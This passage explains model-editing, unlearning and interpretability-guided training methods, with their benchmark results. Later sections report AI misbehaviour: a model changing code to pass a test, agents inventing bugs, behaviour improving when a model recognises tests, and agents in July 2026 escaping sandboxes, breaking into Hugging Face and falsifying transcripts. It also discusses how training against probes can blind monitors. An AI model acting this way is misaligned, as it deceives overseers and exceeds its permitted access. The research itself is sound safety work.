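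To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. False statements make a stricter test because a model might already favour a true answer before the edit. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, single ROME edits succeeded 100% of the time on the original prompt and 96.4% on rewordings. For similar subjects that should keep the old answer, that answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also succeeded on every original prompt, but the old answer was then more probable for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

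ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, by largely the same researchers, inserts many at once and spreads the change over several layers. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys, those of R the differences between the new values and the current outputs, and those of K₀ the keys of facts to preserve. At each layer, the basic formula is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₀ usually comes from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The formula minimises the errors on new and preserved facts together, so it fits each group slightly less accurately than it could fit that group alone.

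Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, removed this compromise. They first find the directions that the preserved keys don't use, known as the null space of K₀, and build a matrix P that projects onto them. Since PK₀ = 0, the change ΔP can't affect the preserved outputs:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Within that space, the method fits the new facts while limiting the size of the change and its effect on earlier edits.

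In the two-neuron layer, suppose the key (0.6, 0.8) needs protection. The only unused direction is (0.8, −0.6). Confining the edit to it, and leaving out the limit on its size, gives

W + ΔP = [[0, 0.75], [2, −0.5]]

The edited key returns (0, 2) and the protected one returns (0.6, 0.8), as intended. But the unprotected key (0, 1) now returns (0.75, −0.5). Protecting that key as well leaves no unused direction. The table shows what each method would then do, with C in the ROME formula calculated from the two protected keys.

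| Method | Edited key, should return (0, 2) | Key (0, 1), should return (0, 1) | Key (0.6, 0.8), should return (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | (0, 2) | (0.29, 0.41) | (0.23, 1.53) |
| MEMIT | (0.18, 1.64) | (0.24, 0.52) | (0.30, 1.40) |
| AlphaEdit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

ROME inserts the new fact even if that damages others, MEMIT gets both the new fact and the existing ones partly wrong, and AlphaEdit can't make the edit. A real layer has more room because it has thousands of dimensions, but 100,000 preserved keys still leave few directions completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore also treats directions that the keys barely use as unused, which makes its protection of existing facts approximate.

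They compared the methods by making 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time. The table gives CounterFact scores in per cent.

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred in rewordings | Similar subjects unaffected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

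ROME's score is near-perfect for single edits but falls after a long sequence of them. The damage depends on the model, since MEMIT still scored 98.6% for new answers in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. AlphaEdit did much better than the others in Llama, but its score for similar subjects still fell by almost 22 points. Its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which may not include those for a neighbouring landmark.

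### What breaks after thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues tested up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
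| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model choosing at random would get about 50%. At 5,000 edits, all four models were close to 50% on rewordings and similar subjects too, which suggests they had lost the old facts along with the new ones. This may be because earlier edits had used up the free directions, as in the two-neuron layer, but that doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

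General abilities declined as well. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Anyone who corrects facts in a model therefore has to retest its safety behaviour, even if the facts are unrelated to safety.

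AlphaEdit also doesn't suit every model design. In Qwen2.5 3B, the new answer won 99.8% of the time and similar subjects lost only four points, but in Gemma 2 2B the new answer won only 45.3% of the time. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, and the researchers suspect that this breaks the method's assumption that a change in W has a proportional effect. Phi-3 3.8B also scored close to chance, but it had done so before any edit, so its result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

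A more worrying problem appeared when the edited models wrote text. One standard measure compares a model's writing about an edited subject with reference texts that fit the new fact. Fang and colleagues report a score of 32.4 for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan got 3.4 and found the text incoherent. Part of the difference comes from a probable fault in the published code, which also lowered the scores of unedited models. Replacing the faulty function appeared to fix the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether another fault or the editing itself was the cause.

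Either way, a 99% success rate here means only that one answer was more probable than another in 99% of cases, not that the model can write a sensible paragraph containing the new fact. Like teacher forcing, described earlier, this kind of test doesn't require the model to write an answer unaided, which is what users need it to do. Anyone editing a model should have it write full answers before and after the edit, and check them for both the fact and the quality of the writing.

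### Facts that should follow from the edit

Changing one fact usually means that others should change too. If an edit places the bridge in California, the model should also give Sacramento as the capital of the bridge's state and be able to include the bridge in a list of Californian landmarks. ROME stores the new fact under a key for the bridge, and a request for Californian landmarks doesn't produce that key. Meng and colleagues found that edits work in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change the landmark it names for that city, so altering both takes two edits.

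The question about the capital mentions the bridge, so it should produce the right key. But ROME chooses v\* for its effect on one prompt. The search might find a vector that represents being in California, or one that only makes the word "California" more likely in answers about the bridge. Only the first would help the model reach "Sacramento". Both would produce "California" on the original prompt, and may do so on close rewordings, so the portability test described earlier is worth running.

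CounterFact's rewordings also keep the subject's name unchanged. A user might instead ask about "the big red bridge in San Francisco", which could produce a quite different key. An editor can handle this by collecting the other names and descriptions people use and testing each one.

An edited model may also fill in details that nobody supplied. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text saying that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. These details fit the false fact, so in one sense the edit generalised well, but it also caused new hallucinations because the model filled gaps with plausible details. Correcting a real error could have the same effect if the model has little other information about the subject.

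### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME edits the layer where restoring activations had the largest effect on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the same approach works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each at several layers, and measured what fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

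Tracing did not show where to edit, since edits did not work best at the layers where it found the strongest effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

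Much of the variation behind those percentages probably comes from the last layer tested. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase, on average, at every other layer, which left little variation there for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. They also tried making the editing task more like tracing, for instance by having the edit restore the right answer when noise is added to the subject's name. Tracing then did predict success to some extent, but editing an early-to-middle layer every time still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

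The residual stream probably explains this. If an edit at layer 6 adds a strong signal for "California" at "Bridge", the signal stays in the stream and later attention heads can copy it to the end of the prompt. An MLP at layer 17 may still add "Nevada", but the stronger "California" signal determines the output, so the edit overrides the stored fact without removing it.

Evidence from November 2026 fits this explanation. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons involved in recalling particular facts and found that models recall a fact through several paths, and that making a model get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 15 of the 18 facts tested required changing between 44 and 273 neurons.

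The paths are readable because their neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In one case that 凤凰网 describes, researchers disabled neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, apparently because the remaining paths still carried enough information to narrow the answer to someone similar. Disabling a wrong fact will therefore probably lead the model to give another plausible answer, unless the edit also supplies the right one or makes the model abstain.

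The two results are compatible. Overriding a fact requires only one place where a new signal can outweigh the others, so a standard choice of layer works about as well as a careful trace. Tracing matters a great deal for removing a fact, because all the paths have to be found.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers use unlearning when they want a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. They train the model to do badly on that subject while keeping its other abilities. They often judge the result with multiple-choice questions and treat a score close to guessing as success.

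In their second post, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had tried to make unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Many of the models did badly on multiple-choice questions when they had to choose a letter, but still gave the right answer the highest probability when Shone and Dunlap compared the full text of the options.

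The methods hide knowledge in different ways. Some work like a backdoor, a trained response to a particular trigger. In this case, text about cybersecurity triggers activity that disrupts the rest of the model's computation. Other methods allow the model to compute the answer but suppress it in the last layers. In some of the models, restoring the earlier behaviour of a small number of neurons brought back suppressed answers.

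Earlier evidence supported the same conclusion. In a 2024 experiment described by 凤凰网, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost. The models recovered most of their accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from the fine-tuning data, so the new training must have restored access to knowledge still in the weights.

Hiding knowledge can be enough when people can reach a model only through its developer's website, because they can't alter its neurons or fine-tune it without permission. It offers much weaker protection when anyone can download the weights. Before releasing them, a developer should test whether a little fine-tuning on the same subject brings the knowledge back. The tests should compare the probabilities the model gives to full answers as well as the letters it chooses on multiple-choice questions.

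### When to use retrieval or retraining

Retrieval is the better choice for most factual corrections. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. When a fact changes, updating the document makes the correction available to every later answer. The model can reason from the passage, so nobody has to make a separate edit for Sacramento, and users can check the source. Retrieval also works with models whose weights are private. It can still fail if the search returns the wrong passage or the model doesn't use the right one, but both faults are easier to find than a damaged weight.

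Editing the weights makes more sense when the facts are few and unlikely to change, and the model has to work without a document collection, such as on a phone with no connection. Even then, developers should keep the original weights and apply all the corrections together to a fresh copy of them. Adding edits every month to an already edited model leads towards the long sequences of edits in which AlphaEdit broke down.

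Retraining a model from scratch to correct one fact would be far too expensive. Further training becomes more reasonable when a whole body of knowledge has changed, such as a country's tax law, because thousands of separate edits would carry a high risk of damaging the model and still miss many consequences of the change. If a model must not contain certain knowledge, developers have the best chance if they keep it out of the training data, because finding and removing every path to it afterwards is so difficult.

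## Training a correction into the model

Formulas for editing weights work on facts that someone has listed. If a model has a habit of answering questions when it doesn't know the answer, the habit affects requests that nobody has listed, so correcting it means changing the model's general behaviour. Steering can do that, but only while someone applies it. Measurements of a model's internals can also guide its training, so that the new weights produce the corrected behaviour with nothing added at run time.

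### Training one layer to steer itself

Steering a model towards "I don't know" changes its activations. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), Yang, Qiu and colleagues at Meta computed the new activations in advance and trained part of one layer to produce them.

1. Ask the model each question ten times. If at least seven answers are right, the question counts as known. If at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown. Drop the rest.
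2. Record the activation h at one layer, at the last token of each question. Let k be the average for known questions and u the average for unknown ones.
3. Compute a target for each question by steering it away from the other group:

   known: t = h + α(k − u)

   unknown: t = h + α(u − k)

4. Train a copy of that part of the layer to minimise the squared distance between its activations and the targets, then put the new weights back into the model.

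The average targets are 1 + 2α times as far apart as the original averages. For example, if known questions average 1 and unknown ones average −1 along the line between the two groups, then with α = 1 the targets average 3 and −3. An ordinary steering vector shifts every question in the same direction, but this layer has to shift the two groups in opposite directions, so it must use whatever distinguishes them in its input. In the researchers' comparison, ordinary steering reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL but made the model less accurate on questions it could already answer.

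The paper reports that CASAL cuts hallucination by about 30% to 40%. Its tables suggest these are percentage points, and individual results range from 18 to 52 points. The hallucination rate is the share of unknown questions that the model attempts and gets wrong. The table gives percentages before and after training. In the top two rows, the test questions come from a different source or group than the training questions. The bottom row is for a model that processes images and text.

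| Test questions | Hallucination rate | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, web | 50.7 → 32.4 | 7.9 → 11.7 | 95.8 → 90.1 |
| PopQA, second group | 74.4 → 23.4 | 18.2 → 19.1 | 91.1 → 84.3 |
| WorldCuisines, photographs of food | 72.4 → 33.3 | 13.9 → 25.4 | 76.7 → 90.4 |

The reduction is real, but the models also handled answerable questions less well, by an amount that varied between datasets. Accuracy on known questions fell by about six or seven points in the two text tests, and the image model refused almost twice as many questions it could have answered.

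In a harder test, the researchers trained the model on TriviaQA and tested it on EntityQA, a dataset from Ferrando and colleagues' study of familiar names. After CASAL training, the model hallucinated on 11.7% of unknown questions. The paper gives the starting rate as 50.7%, but that rate and the starting accuracy are identical to those for TriviaQA's web questions, so they may be a copying error. This doesn't affect the comparison with other kinds of training. The hallucination rate was 23.1% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 18.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 12.8% after reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. All three methods made the model refuse more known questions than CASAL did.

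CASAL's clearest advantage is that it needs less data and computation. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800, and it used less than a thirtieth of LoRA's computation per token. The usual methods have to run the whole model to score an answer, whereas CASAL compares activations at one layer and one position. The comparison between methods leaves out the ten answers per question needed for labelling, but the other methods used the same labels.

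Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and scientific reasoning stayed within half a point of the original model's. CASAL also reduced hallucination by 42.9 points in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. But Yang and colleagues tested only short answers and left reasoning models for later work. Like the H-Neuron studies, CASAL discards questions the model gets right only some of the time, so it mainly teaches the model to abstain.

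### Using probes as a source of rewards

Long answers are harder to train on because each can contain dozens of claims, and someone has to check every one. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to check claims with little compute. They tested the method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), on Google's Gemma 3 12B.

They first had Gemma answer questions from fields such as medicine, law and history. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out the checkable claims and looked them up on the web. These labels trained the probes, which do the following work:

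1. One probe finds each claim in an answer, and another estimates the probability that it is false.
2. If the probability is high, the model receives a separate prompt asking it to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
3. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the highly graded responses more likely.

Retractions and corrections need separate probes because a good retraction only has to identify the doubtful claim, while a good correction must also replace it with a true one. The full reward is a product:

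reward = legibility × relevance × probe grade

The original Gemma scores legibility and relevance from the text. Because the scores are multiplied, an unreadable correction gets almost no reward, even if the probe grades it highly. The researchers also adjusted the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40, since the model could otherwise have learned to favour retractions, which are easier.

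The probes detect information that Gemma doesn't use well in its own judgements. In one test, the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each hallucination. Choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by the scores Gemma gave them when asked.

The probes are also much cheaper than Gemini. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The $3,818 doesn't include the labels needed to train the probes. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary, gives about $2,500 for a longer run of 360 steps, so the cost is only approximate.

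### Where the 58% reduction comes from

RLFR's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucination, but most of that requires the probes to keep running after training. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the complete system prevents or fixes about 58:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed |
| --- | --- |
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the text that follows | 35 |
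| Corrections and retractions fix false claims directly | 12.5 |

Only the first 10 remain if someone removes the probes. The largest part comes from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it. A corrected date, for example, can prevent later claims that would have relied on the wrong one. The corrections may also make the rest of the answer more cautious. These answers contained an average of 59.1 checkable claims, against 63.6 in the original model's. Much of this effect needs no training, since inserted corrections prevented 24.9 of every 100 hallucinations in the untrained model under the same monitoring.

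The direct fixes are few because errors get through at every stage. Of the roughly 55 hallucinations the trained model still produces, the probes catch 56%, or about 31. The model properly corrects or retracts 58% of those, or about 18. The net gain is only 12.5, presumably because some interventions spoil true claims. The full system also writes 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and uses the probes to pick one, which slows it down and improves the total slightly.

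If the corrections stay outside the answer, as notes for the reader, the total reduction is 31%. Monitoring the untrained model and inserting corrections gives about the same reduction. A team that can run probes alongside its model could therefore get roughly half the benefit without reinforcement learning.

Training did little damage to the model's other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks stayed within about a point. Without inserted corrections, the model made as many checkable claims as it did before training, so the 10% improvement didn't come from saying less. In rare cases, repeated insertions made an answer break down into incoherent text. All the hallucination figures depend on Gemini, which graded the final answers with the same tools and prompts used to label the probes' training data. The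 researchers checked samples by hand, but a consistent error by Gemini could affect both the labels and the grades.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

*goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, raises a common objection to Goodfire's work, which is that if developers optimise a model against an interpretability tool, the tool eventually stops working. Training may change the signal the tool reads without changing the behaviour it was meant to measure. Developers would then have a model that still has the fault and a tool that no longer detects it. Critics call the practice "the most forbidden technique" because losing the ability to detect the fault could be worse than failing to fix it.

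Goodfire replies that its design avoids the most direct way this could happen. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text. Changes to the new model's own activations don't affect the score, so it can raise its reward only by writing different text. After training, the probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the frozen copy's, even though the researchers had used the probes' scores to train the new model.

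This is good evidence for one behaviour in one model after 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues say more optimisation could plausibly change the result. Their comparison of the two sets of activations also comes from a single run, and measures how well the probes help choose among 32 responses. Even with a frozen copy, some text may score well without being accurate. A web search can catch this for factual claims, but there may be no outside check for a trait such as honesty about a model's own aims, which is where developers would most want the probe to remain independent of training.

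In other experiments, the outcome depended on the training method. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe readings as the signal for correcting behaviour and added a penalty for changing ordinary answers. Unlike in RLFR, the probes read the activations of the model being trained. With fixed probes, the readings improved but harmful behaviour largely persisted. When the researchers kept refitting the probes as the model changed, Qwen3 14B's honesty score on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly after this training.

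Even then, the training did not always produce the behaviour a developer would want. Models trained against a harmfulness probe rarely refused dangerous requests openly. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were garbled. A probe can detect a bad answer without specifying what the model should say instead.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found a difference between methods, with toxicity remaining detectable after training on preferences between answers but not after supervised fine-tuning. An accurate probe can still make a poor reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe could identify correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly in a model with half a billion parameters. When they added the probe's output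 to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

These results contradict the claim that training on internal signals always ruins them, but they don't show that any particular signal is safe to train on. In the replies to *goodfire and training on interpretability*, the researcher Steven Byrnes takes no position on Goodfire but argues that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards could be very helpful for safety. A developer who trains on internal signals should reserve some measurements for testing, including checks of behaviour that don't rely on internals.

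### Choosing what a model learns from its data

RLFR is an early example of what Goodfire calls intentional design. Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes the aim in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* as controlling what a model learns from each training example.

Suppose the training data consists of correct mathematics written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the pirate speech. To separate them, Goodfire uses the gradient, which shows how a change in the activations would affect the training score. For each SAE feature i, it computes

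sᵢ = average over tokens of zᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where zᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction and g is the gradient in the residual stream. The result is a list of named features that the example would affect. In Goodfire's illustration, the list includes mathematics and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A person, or another model following written principles, could then decide which of these the model should learn.

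Carrying out that choice is harder than making the list. McGrath reports that deleting the part of the gradient that points towards pirate speech fails because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire therefore tries to avoid "fighting" gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights to fit the data. The essay says that suitable algorithms exist and can so far shape relatively simple behaviours, but it doesn't set them out.

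McGrath responds to the dispute over probes by proposing interpretability tools that need little compute for training and different, more thorough ones for testing. This would work best if the two sets of tools failed in different ways. But many of the tools, as McGrath acknowledges, rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training could make a model harder to read with both sets at once.

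### Steering towards a fault during training

One published method that Goodfire draws on is persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. These are difference-of-means steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy. Developers can subtract a vector at run time or add it during fine-tuning at a chosen strength, ε.

The second use, called preventive steering, pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service chats that contain useful answers and a lot of flattery. If the vector already produces the flattery, training doesn't have to change the weights as much to match the chats. The company removes the vector when training ends, and the model should keep the useful answers without becoming as flattering as it otherwise would.

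*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on deliberately malicious answers. A judge model then scored how "evil" its answers to new questions were, from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with preventive steering at ε = 2. A random vector of the same length barely lowered the score. Preventive steering could also weaken a trait the model already had. Training an already malicious model on more malicious data with the vector left its score 61 points lower than the same training without it.

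Stronger steering lowered the score further, to 2.8 at ε = 9, but it also kept the model from learning harmless behaviour. The researchers tested this by rewriting all the malicious answers in capital letters. A perfectly selective method would have let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be malicious. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals, but after training with steering at ε = 2, only 50.8% were. In the customer-service example, a strong vector might therefore remove some of the useful behaviour along with the flattery.

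Their measurements help explain how the method works. Without the vector, the training data pushed the activations towards malice. With it, the push reversed, apparently because the vector supplied more malice than the data called for. To test whether this mattered, the researchers controlled the direction of the push themselves in a shorter training run:

| Push along the "evil" direction | Score after training |
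| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Forced away from malice | 0.5 |
| Deleted | 89.6 |

Deleting the push made almost no difference, which supports McGrath's claim about pirate speech. But the reversal explains only part of the protection. When the researchers used preventive steering but deleted the push, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below the score without protection.

Preventive steering worked much less well against hallucination, lowering the score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3 4B. Inoculation prompting, which adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait during training, lowered the Qwen3 score to 56.3. It also left Llama 3.1 8B with a malice score of 0.9, compared with 55.8 under preventive steering. The vector's main advantage was in weakening traits the model already had, where prompts had only a slight effect.

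Preventive steering can also change safety behaviour when the target trait barely changes. Its developers recommended it partly because it preserved general-knowledge scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also measured refusals in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers, with and without the hallucination vector. Without the vector, 89% to 100% of the trait remained on their scale.

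| Model | Hallucination score at full strength | Success of attacks seeking harmful answers, without and with the vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Fine-tuning on false answers seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and the vector mostly counteracted this. That side effect was useful, but vectors for sycophancy had mixed effects on safety. In Llama, attacks succeeded slightly more often on one benchmark (11.9%, up from 8.2%), while unsafe answers became less common on another. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests on the second benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could be chance. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the vector's strength changed, so testing on MMLU alone would not have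 detected these changes in safety.

Two related methods use directions during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions from the residual stream while the model trains. Someone has to identify these directions first, usually by reading texts that activate them. *VSPO* (2026) uses a vector to steer a model towards more varied behaviour during reinforcement learning. Training can then reinforce the preferred behaviour so that it lasts without the vector.

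### Training reflections that the model never writes

Counterfactual reflection training uses knowledge of a model's internals to choose its training text. Results from the Jacobian lens suggested that models reason silently with the concepts they are ready to put into words. If so, training a model to talk about honesty when someone interrupts it should also change how it behaves when nobody interrupts.

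In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5.

1. Take ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, let the model start each one, and stop it at a random point.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Give the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and have it write a reflection that applies them to the task.
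4. Remove the principles from the example, then fine-tune the model to produce the reflection. The training scores only the reflection, and leaves out the model's actions before it.

In one training example, the model had changed a form's code to make a failing test pass, and in its reflection it acknowledged that this was deceptive. The example doesn't show an honest repair, so any improvement in later coding has to come from what the model learned by writing about the mistake.

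The researchers never asked for reflections during testing. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and created one itself. They asked Haiku for a progress report and had another model score it from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The other test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. The last column shows the trained model's score after the researchers removed the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection that training had made more active.

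| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Removing the directions undid most of the improvement on invented bugs but left the original model's score at 0.25. This is strong evidence that the new concepts made the model more honest there. The role-play result is less clear, because removing the directions also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the improvement on role-play must depend on something else.

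The role-plays differ considerably from the training tasks, so the training also worked in at least one new kind of situation. But both tests concern honesty rather than factual accuracy, and the researchers don't yet know how widely the method works or whether it can teach more specific habits.

### Permanence, cost and evidence

All four methods change the weights, but they differ in how much of their benefit remains without extra equipment at run time.

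| Method | What remains without run-time help | Main cost | Evidence that it generalises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CASAL | The whole measured benefit | As few as 640 labelled questions, and training part of one layer | New sets of short questions, images and one mixture-of-experts model |
| RLFR | About 10 of the 58 points | Labels for the probes, reinforcement learning, and probes at run time for the rest | New long-answer questions in the same fields, for one model |
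| Preventive steering | The whole measured benefit | Building a vector and adding it to a fine-tuning run | Several traits and models, with weak results for hallucination |
| Counterfactual reflection training | The whole measured benefit | Ten thousand reflections and a fine-tuning run | Two honesty tests, for one model |

None of these results establishes that a correction survives later fine-tuning on an unrelated task. A team that plans to keep training its model should save the data and vectors so it can reapply the correction.

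The methods have also been tested against different alternatives. CASAL has the best evidence of an advantage over ordinary training, because its developers compared it with three standard methods using the same questions. A prompt often worked better than preventive steering. For RLFR, Goodfire estimated what rewards from Gemini would cost but didn't train a model with them, so we don't know whether the more expensive rewards would have produced a more accurate model. The main reflection results compare the trained Haiku only with Haiku before that training. Fine-tuning Haiku directly on honest progress reports would be an obvious alternative to test, and it would be easier to explain to the people who approve the change.

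## What laboratories use today and the dates researchers propose

At the end of 2026, large AI companies use interpretability mainly to test their models before release and to monitor them. There is no documented case of a company using activation edits or formula-based weight edits in a regular public product. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to the version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, but that was a demonstration. Companies keep many details of their systems private, so an undisclosed edit is possible.

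### Steering a model that recognises tests

The best-documented edit to a leading model before its release was meant to bring out bad behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (acting against the developers' intentions) unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved better when it recognised one. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

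The researchers built the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not work better. Steering suits this kind of work because the edit only has to last as long as the test, and customers don't see any clumsy answers it produces. But the edit must not cause the behaviour that the researchers want to measure, and Google DeepMind calls checking this a core difficulty. If random vectors of the same length had produced misbehaviour in 3% of cases, only about five of the eight percentage points would be evidence of what the model does when it doesn't recognise a test.

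### Reading activations

Anthropic also reads activations without changing them. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's work on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Researchers used gradients to find which features influenced a response. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". The experiment with desperation features showed that such labels need checking.

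Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into ordinary text, so that nobody has to interpret a list of features. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay, objects that this text can describe things the model never computed, and that a reader can't trace it to a particular part of the activation.

Probes take little enough compute to run in products. In January 2026, Google researchers reported that probes for detecting misuse were running in public versions of its Gemini models. A probe can be useful for monitoring and still be too inaccurate to trigger an edit. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and a probe catches 90% of these attempts but also flags 1% of ordinary conversations. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 attempts and raises 9,999 false alarms. A monitoring system can send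 the flagged conversations, about 1% of the total, to a slower, more accurate check. An edit triggered by the same probe would alter about 111 ordinary conversations for every real attempt it caught.

### An incident that nobody traced through the internals

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators' evidence consisted of a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

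The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report, and Henry found none of them in OpenAI's 51-page report either. Neither report relies on evidence from model internals, though someone at OpenAI may have examined them. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A probe needs activations, so even a very good one would have been useless after the incident unless someone had saved the activations at the time or could run the model again.

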